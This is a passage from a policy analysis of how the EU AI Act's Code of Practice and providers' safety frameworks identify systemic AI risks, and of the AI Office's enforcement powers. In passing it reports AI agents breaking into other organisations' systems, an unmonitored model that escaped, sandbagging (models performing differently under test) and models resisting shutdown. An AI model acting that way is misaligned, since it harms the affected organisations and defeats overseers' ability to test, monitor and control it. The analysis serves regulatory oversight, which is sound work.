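Most of these figures would be hard to interpret. If officials approve 99% of an AI system's decisions, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped checking. An authority could find out by inserting a few deliberate errors and counting how many the officials catch. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence, and where the tipping points are.

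Kasirzadeh suggests that setting such thresholds would require risk analysis, historical comparisons, a range of expert opinion and regular updates. This could produce a useful warning level, though probably not a precise one.

The EU's advisers support more public capacity of this kind. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* is a joint statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published on 16 November 2026. It calls for continuous monitoring and for Europe to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. It also recommends stronger testing and human oversight where a deployment would be difficult to reverse, which is a better criterion for gradual harms than speed.

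Monitoring would achieve little if nobody could act on the results. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in their survey had the power to act on their findings.

Giving the state more power has its own dangers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to control another can shift the problem from the second to the first. If people lost their wages and came to depend on government payments, for example, the government would gain power over them. A monitoring body should therefore publish its figures and let outside researchers check them, so that the government is not alone in knowing how much influence people have lost.

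### Competition law

Competition law is the most direct remedy for company dominance. Authorities can demand information, block mergers and fine companies for abuse. They do not have to rely on a company's assessment of itself or show that the harm is specific to the most advanced models.

EU law prohibits abusing a dominant position, but not holding one. A company that wins most of the market with a better model may have done nothing illegal, even if governments come to depend on it.

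The EU is also concerned about where the companies are based. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups, warned in September that the drive to expand cloud and AI capacity could make Europe even more dependent on foreign technology companies (EESC, 2026). It wants the EU to use funding and public procurement to support European providers.

More competition would not necessarily slow a gradual loss of influence, and could speed it up. The five providers in the invented example compete and have equal shares, so none is likely to be dominant. Competition might make their models cheaper and encourage authorities to replace more officials with AI. If a European company took over from one of the five, AI would still make 60% of the decisions, and appeals would still not work.

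## What providers' published frameworks list

The published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all list versions of the four specified risks. None lists a systemic risk that clearly falls outside those four, although research done by AI comes close. Providers have little reason to describe their own market power as a danger, but the frameworks also leave out most other risks beyond the four.

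The Code requires each signatory to write a Framework on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks. Signatories send the full text to the AI Office, but the public sees at most a summary or a voluntary safety policy that the company wrote for wider purposes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names twelve companies with published policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI but not Mistral.

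| Company | Document | Risks it lists |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | The four specified risks |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, as of July 2026 | The four specified risks, plus sabotage by AI alongside loss of control |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary), as of July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
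| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; automated AI research |
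| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control |
| Mistral | None in METR's count of December 2025 | |

A "misaligned" model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Microsoft and Amazon documents are older than the final Code, so they are weak evidence of what those companies do under it.

The leading companies describe their search for other risks only in general terms. OpenAI refers to a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that include "systematic risk identification". According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but it does this work outside both of its frameworks.

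A company could easily publish more. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that follows the Code. The developer reviews risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then selects further risks using criteria similar to the Code's characteristics. In one version, the developer also promises to publish which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each.

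### OpenAI's summary under the Code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the most useful of these documents because OpenAI presents it as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It names no candidate risk that OpenAI considered and rejected.

OpenAI's document also serves as the safety framework that California requires under SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The company therefore uses "systemic risk" to mean both the EU's concept and California's "catastrophic risk". Its definition covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from its most advanced models, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

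Those figures come from California, not from the EU's rules. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and it also requires the model to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyber attack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
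- evade the control of its developer or user

This list is closed, so California's legislature would have to amend the law to add a new danger. If a new kind of harm killed 10,000 people, it would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless it fitted one of the three descriptions. Harm from many AI agents selling the same assets at once would probably not fit any of them. With a closed list, though, companies know what they must assess, and they cannot dismiss a listed danger because older models pose it too.

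OpenAI's own definition is more open, since it gives the California figures only as examples of severe harm. But it does not mention fundamental rights or the Act's conditions on market impact and spread. It also does not make clear how OpenAI would classify large-scale discrimination by hiring agents.

OpenAI's work on the risks it lists is unfinished. Its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control are still "exploratory". It lists nuclear and radiological threats, but builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

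OpenAI reviews this framework at least once a year, taking account of new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. It promises to publish material changes within 30 days, which would presumably include the addition of a fifth category.

### How OpenAI decides what to track

OpenAI has a separate, voluntary policy for the dangers it considers most serious, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) described this policy as still the foundation of its approach. A risk must meet all five of the policy's criteria before OpenAI makes the capability behind it a "Tracked Category", with regular tests and safeguards.

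| Criterion | What it requires | Closest match in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | The risk could stem from the model |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the capability behind the harm | None |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Significant impact, with no figure |
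| Net new | Without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm on that scale, or as cheaply, with tools from 2021, for example | Specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible remedy | High velocity and irreversibility, neither of them compulsory |

This version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities.

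The measurability requirement differs most from the Code, which accepts qualitative estimates and invokes the precautionary principle for risks with little data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. A threat nobody has described yet cannot meet the criteria, however large it turns out to be.

OpenAI partly answers this objection with "Research Categories", which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. One is sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do by performing differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI promises to study these capabilities, develop ways to measure them, and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

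The Code has no such middle category. A provider that finds too little evidence to call emotional dependence systemic can leave it out and has no express duty to keep studying it. A public list of unresolved risks would be a sensible addition.

The "net new" criterion also has an advantage over the Code's specificity test, because OpenAI suggests a fixed point of comparison. If the comparison is always with the tools of 2021, a risk still counts as net new after cheaper models gain the same capabilities. OpenAI gives 2021 only as an example and could choose a later year, but the AI Office could adopt the idea and set one date for all providers.

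### Which harms each test would exclude

Applying both tests to the same harms shows how much the results depend on the criteria. The results below are estimates, except for those in the last two rows.

| Harm | OpenAI's five criteria | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Herd selling that costs €25 billion | Excluded, because the damage is too small | Probably systemic if the best agents make it much likelier |
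| Unfair decisions by advanced hiring agents | Probably excluded as not severe enough | Possibly systemic |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Probably excluded, because it is slow and hard to measure | Doubtful, because specificity is unproven |
| People's gradual loss of influence | Excluded until someone can measure it | Doubtful once cheap models can replace people |
| Voice-cloning fraud that costs $300 billion, if cheap models do it equally well | Could qualify, because 2021 tools could not do it on that scale | Excluded as not specific to the best models |
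| Mass manipulation | Excluded by OpenAI in April 2025 | Always systemic |
| Help with nuclear weapons | A Research Category | Always systemic |

OpenAI's criteria exclude more slow harms, and the Code excludes more harms that have become common. Neither test is simply stricter.

OpenAI and the Code's drafters disagreed about the risks in the last two rows. OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a category since 2023. It removed the category in its April 2025 update, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Three months later, the final Code made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks.

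OpenAI had recently considered manipulation, one of the Code's four risks, and decided that it did not belong among its top priorities. OpenAI did not write its criteria for the Code, and it continued to ban political manipulation and investigate influence operations. But if the Code had relied entirely on providers' own selection, OpenAI would probably have left manipulation out.

Other companies may share this blind spot. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source of the five criteria, and companies that use the same criteria will tend to miss the same risks.

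### Categories that companies have added

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* found that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks the Code names when it appeared. For example, Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

Manipulation then spread from one framework to the next:

- In September 2025, Google added it as a new category, covering models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. A company representative said Google had developed new tests for it, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).
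- In December 2025, Anthropic described its compliance framework without mentioning manipulation. By July 2026, its description included the category.
- In May 2026, OpenAI included manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, a year after dropping it from its voluntary one.

Google may have added the category anyway, since it was already researching the subject. But California's law does not require companies to assess manipulation, so the Code is the most likely reason Anthropic and OpenAI made the change.

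The evidence that companies act on their own initiative is better for AI research done by AI. In April 2025, OpenAI split its old "model autonomy" category and began tracking self-improvement separately. It reasoned that AI could speed up research so much that new dangers would appear faster than its staff could identify and control them. OpenAI presented the change as a result of its own risk analysis, not as a response to an incident.

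Anthropic's voluntary policy also covers automated research, which the company named as one of four catastrophic risks in a June 2026 proposal for regulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Automated research mostly overlaps with loss of control, because the Code mentions self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model. But if a company's models sped up its research tenfold while obeying every instruction, the company might soon be far more powerful than its competitors or the governments that regulate it, even though nobody had lost control of the models. A provider could reasonably treat this as a further systemic risk, under the heading of concentration of power. Anthropic's public description of its compliance framework does not list it as one.

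These companies seem much more willing to add dangers from future capabilities than harms from products they already sell. Their safety teams specialise in such capabilities, which may be enough to explain this. It is also more comfortable to warn that a model may soon automate research, which makes the model sound impressive, than that lonely customers are becoming dependent on it.

Incidents have so far changed how OpenAI handles known risks more than which risks it lists. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities as reasons for tightening safeguards in August 2026. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI responded with monitoring that uses about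 20% more computing power. This is a substantial change in how it handles cyber offence, which was already on its list.

### How much the silence proves

A provider may have told the AI Office about a further risk in a confidential Model Report without disclosing it publicly. Signatories also identify risks separately for each model, so a company-wide list could omit a risk that applies to only one model.

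The lack of any mention of further risks is more informative in OpenAI's case. The Code requires a signatory's Framework to explain how the signatory will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, so METR advises developers to include every selected risk in this part of the document, "not just the four key risks". If OpenAI had selected a further risk by May 2026, an accurate summary would probably have included it.

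The evidence from Google's framework and Anthropic's voluntary policy is weaker because both documents serve purposes beyond the EU's rules. Either company could list more risks in its confidential Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

A short published list can also contain a hidden value judgement. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths is one, though it looks technical, because no experiment can show that a risk of 5,000 deaths should have a category and a risk of 500 should not. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that companies make dozens of such choices and can comply with the Code while disclosing little about them.

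She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the steps at which companies make these judgements, starting with risk identification. Each provider would then record what it decided at each step and why, without the Office dictating the answer. For further risks, the record could be a one-page table of the candidates considered and the characteristic each one lacked. Companies could leave out details that would help criminals, but they would find it harder to justify withholding the whole table, since disclosing whether they considered a risk such as discrimination would reveal few secrets.

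### Why a provider might look harder, or not

A hypothetical provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Assessing a further risk would cost it €10 million and delay a release, losing it another €50 million in sales. If avoiding the fine were its only reason to assess the risk, it would do so only if it thought that leaving the risk out carried more than a 10% chance of the maximum fine (60 ÷ 600).

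That chance is probably much lower, because a provider that considered a risk and rejected it for a defensible reason may not have broken any rule. A small fine would deter the provider even less.

Competition can also affect how much risk a company considers acceptable. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The conditions are serious, since OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and conclude that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

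The people who would look for new risks also compete with product teams for money and attention. In 2023, OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream to find "unknown unknowns", risks nobody had yet thought of. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

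Companies also have good commercial reasons to look for new risks. A company can fix a problem more cheaply if it discovers it before release than through lawsuits. SpaceX's estimate of its legal risks from Grok is many times the cost of the assessment in the example. A company that studies a new risk early can also influence the tests that regulators later expect from everyone.

The threat of lawsuits can either encourage or discourage a company from checking whether its chatbot may harm vulnerable users. If the company records that it may, the users' lawyers can use the document to show that the company knew. If it never checked, they can argue that it was negligent. The company is safest if it checks and acts on what it finds, but its own lawyers may still prefer that it put as little as possible in writing.

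These benefits are strongest for harms a court can trace to one company, such as a suicide after months of conversations with its chatbot. They are much weaker for diffuse harms, for which a particular company may never be held responsible.

Naming a further risk also puts a signatory at a disadvantage if its competitors do not do the same. It must test for the risk, justify its conclusions to the AI Office and perhaps delay its model while they release theirs. Companies could reduce this disadvantage by naming risks together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the forum could also make it easier for them to agree on a short list. An authority that asks every provider about the same risk removes the disadvantage without relying on providers to agree.

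## How the AI Office and the Scientific Panel can raise a new risk

The AI Office and the Scientific Panel can each name a new risk. The Office can also ask every major provider about the same risk, and since 2 August 2026 a provider that gives a misleading answer can face a fine. Naming a risk is quick and needs little proof, but the provider can reject it. Forcing a provider to act takes far more evidence, and the provider gets several chances to argue that the risk is not systemic.

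| Route | Who uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a risk | AI Office, Scientific Panel, or initiatives the AI Office has endorsed | Signatories must take it into account when they list candidate risks |
| Guidance on the Act | AI Office | Signatories should read the Code in line with it |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Scientific Panel | The Commission may investigate |
| Information request (Article 91) | Commission | The provider must answer correctly and completely |
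| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office | The provider must give access to its model |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Commission | The provider must reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Revision of the Code | AI Office, with outside experts | Could add a fifth risk that every signatory must assess |

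### Naming a risk without formal powers

The AI Office could publish a two-page note on herd selling. Under Measure 2.1, every signatory would have to take the note into account when it next compiled its list. The Office would not need to prove that the risk was systemic or accuse any company of breaking the law.

The Scientific Panel could do the same. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed the Panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, and the Panel publishes its opinions and recommendations. A published opinion on a new risk would count under Measure 2.1 even if the Panel never issued a formal alert.

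Under this route, a signatory can take the information into account and still reject the risk, and companies that have not signed the Code have no duty to consider it. The AI Office could reduce both problems by following its note with an information request under Article 91, which applies to providers whether or not they have signed. The Commission could then ask each provider whether it had considered herd selling and why it had left it out.

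Guidance could help providers with the next step, deciding whether a risk is systemic. For example, the AI Office could say which older model to use for comparison. Its public guidance on new kinds of risk is still tentative. In an FAQ on AI agents, the European Commission points to the parts of the Code that deal with autonomy and tool use, but calls its views "only preliminary at this stage".

Fortune (2026) reported that when enforcement began, a Commission press statement listed "threats to fundamental rights" as a systemic risk alongside the Code's four. The statement is not legal guidance, and it does not settle how such threats would pass the specificity test. But Measure 2.1 covers public releases, so a signatory would now find it hard to justify leaving fundamental rights off its list of candidate risks.

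The study of the Code that DG CNECT published in October 2026 covers who is responsible for risk inside a company, not how to identify risks, but its method would also suit Measure 2.1. The study analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist. A similar study of risk identification could settle how widely a provider has to search for risks.

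### From a first warning to a binding demand

Suppose a software company builds cash-management agents on one provider's model. During a minor market scare, its customers' agents all sell the same bonds within minutes, and the damage stays small only because the market is about to close. The company tells the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for businesses that build on models. According to Mätzler, the Office has also launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

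The Scientific Panel hears of the case and wants to know how many other companies use such agents. It cannot demand this information from the provider and has to send a request to the Commission instead. At least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it.

If the figures look worrying, the Panel can issue a qualified alert by a simple majority. Under Article 90, it needs reason to suspect that the model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". This condition does not mention systemic risk, although the article's title does, so the Panel can arguably issue an alert before anyone has applied the specificity test.

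The Commission may act on the alert but does not have to. If it does, it must first inform the AI Board, which brings together the member states. It then asks for the provider's risk assessment. The provider replies that it considered herd selling and rejected it as a systemic risk, because agents built on older models would sell too.

The AI Office can now consult the Board and evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, lets the Office request as much access as the provider's employees have, including to the model's parameters and the servers it runs on. The Office can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The Commission may appoint outside experts and can choose members of the Panel without an open call.

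The evaluators simulate 200 market scares. Agents using the new model cause a crash in 60 of them, compared with 15 for a model well behind the frontier. If these results raise "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation under Article 93, such as a delay before agents can make large sales.

Before making the request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to introduce the delay, the Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action. If the provider offers nothing, the Commission can send the request and fine the provider if it intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

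Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties on general-purpose models, but oddly does not mention Article 55. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation, but Article 93 gives it no express power to order the provider to add a risk to its assessment. It could still fine the provider for breaching Article 55 by leaving the risk out.

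### Where the process could stall

The most obvious danger is that the Commission does nothing after an alert, since the Act provides only that it "may" use its powers and sets no deadline for deciding whether to use them.

The process also works badly for harms that involve several companies, because an alert has to concern "a general-purpose AI model" and a concrete risk. If three providers each supplied a fifth of the agents, the Panel might need three alerts and might struggle to show that any one model was dangerous enough. A gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to describe in such an alert.

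Finding evaluators could also take time. When the Commission checks an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but many of the people who know the most advanced models best have worked with the companies that make them.

The Implementing Regulation offers a faster option. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. But it must first find that the provider appears to have broken the Act. That would be much easier to show if the provider had ignored one of the four specified risks than if it had considered a new risk and rejected it in good faith. A provider might also challenge the power itself, since neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures.

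### Can the provider argue that the risk is not systemic?

A provider can make this argument at almost every stage, but it gets stronger as the consequences become more serious.

This argument is a poor reason to refuse an evaluation, since evaluations are partly meant to investigate systemic risks, but it is a better defence against a demand for mitigation. Suppose agents built on the provider's previous model caused a crash in 52 of the 200 simulations. The provider could say that its new model had increased the risk by only 15% compared with the previous one, while the AI Office would say that the risk was four times as great as with the older model. The law does not specify which comparison is right. However, the Commission needs only a serious and substantiated concern, not proof.

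The Commission might avoid an argument over whether a risk is systemic by restricting or recalling the model. The point of Article 93 that covers these measures does not mention systemic risk and requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong reasons for such a drastic step.

The provider has the strongest procedural protections when the Commission seeks to fine it. Under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Implementing Regulation gives the provider access to the Commission's file and at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

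The Commission can fine a provider for leaving out a further risk only if it also finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A provider would have a good defence if it had tested for herd selling and recorded a reasonable argument for rejecting it, but a much weaker one if it had ignored a published warning from the AI Office. The two-page note would therefore make later enforcement easier, even though it would not oblige anyone to accept the risk.

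### What has happened since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions with providers, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". The Commission keeps its formal powers for when these discussions are not enough.

Its first formal requests, on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, who represents providers, says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission later confirmed it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

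Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Her examples did not include the search for further risks, although the questions on Article 55 could have covered it.

In October, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes what the Commission wanted to know:

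- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

The last question is the most forward-looking because it concerns a possible source of danger as well as past incidents. But a model that people cannot monitor would most naturally fall under loss of control, which the Code already lists.

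The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The European Commission's page on the Panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no qualified alert.

In November, members of the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and academia, discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice, according to Uuk. This is a better sign for unlisted risks, because advice on companions could bring emotional dependence to the AI Office's attention. However, Measure 2.1 does not name the Forum among the bodies whose information signatories must consider.

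As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The companies may have a defence unrelated to the definition of systemic risk, because the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. The outcome will also matter for new risks, because providers would often first notice one during internal tests.

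The AI Office is also looking at ways to give outsiders a closer view of that work. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which independent experts get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. One question for the workshop is how evaluators could expand the scope of their work during an evaluation. If they could, an expert studying loss of control who noticed that all the agents made identical trades could investigate that too.

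### What the Code's chairs recommended

When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter warned that the text alone would not be enough. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they asked the Commission to create a way to update the Code regularly, such as every two years, and to allow emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between updates, the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments.

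On that timetable, the first regular update would be due in July 2027. Revision is slow. The original Code took nine months to write, although the chairs thought later reviews could be less thorough. But only a revision could stop signatories from disputing whether a new risk counts. If the Code named herd selling as a fifth specified risk, no signatory could dismiss it because older models cause it too. The drafters would still have to decide that it met the Act's definition, and a company that disagreed could withdraw from the Code.

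The chairs' most relevant proposal was a technical foresight unit. They praised the AI Office's staff but said urgent deadlines took up the staff's time, leaving it "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". The Office has since done some of this work. In November, it presented the Advisory Forum with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. That is useful, but an occasional review doesn't replace a team with time to look for risks that nobody has reported.

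The chairs' other institutional proposals have made uneven progress:

| Recommendation | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 100 staff in the AI safety unit | More than 40 |
| 200 staff to implement the Act | More than 140 in the whole AI Office, which also has other work |
| A dedicated whistleblower channel | The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool |
| More active international engagement | Virkkunen says the EU is raising AI incidents through the G7, the G20 and the UN |

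The staff figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower number for the unit that uses the new powers. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

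If the number of companies with systemic-risk models were 15, the upper end of the chairs' estimate, 40 people would be fewer than three per company. They would have to read Model Reports, investigate incidents and evaluate models before they could look for new risks.

### How active should the regulator be?

The main arguments for an active regulator are that the AI Office can compare reports from every major provider and that it loses no sales by naming a risk. Companies also tend to respond when a public authority names a risk, as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done over manipulation and TikTok over addictive design.

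In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other campaign groups called on the EU to follow the Commission's information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also argued that the EU should be able to check what providers tell it, because the most demanding duties rely on companies' own statements.

Providers have a legitimate interest in knowing the rules before they train a model. If the AI Office named a new risk a week before a release, it could delay the release by months. Frequent warnings could also create an unofficial second list of risks without the consultation that went into the Code, and might distract a small safety unit from the gravest dangers. Closing a case does not give a provider lasting certainty either, because the Commission can reopen it if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

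The present rules are not very certain either. A provider has to guess whether the AI Office would regard emotional dependence or discrimination by hiring agents as systemic. With a published warning, it and its competitors would at least know what to examine. The need for legal certainty is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid surprise fines than to avoid early warnings.

The AI Office could respect both interests by leaving time between raising a risk and enforcing against it. It might publish its note on herd selling in March, ask every provider in September what it had concluded about the risk, and consider fines only for those that had not seriously examined it. If agents began to crash markets in the meantime, the Office could still use its urgent powers.
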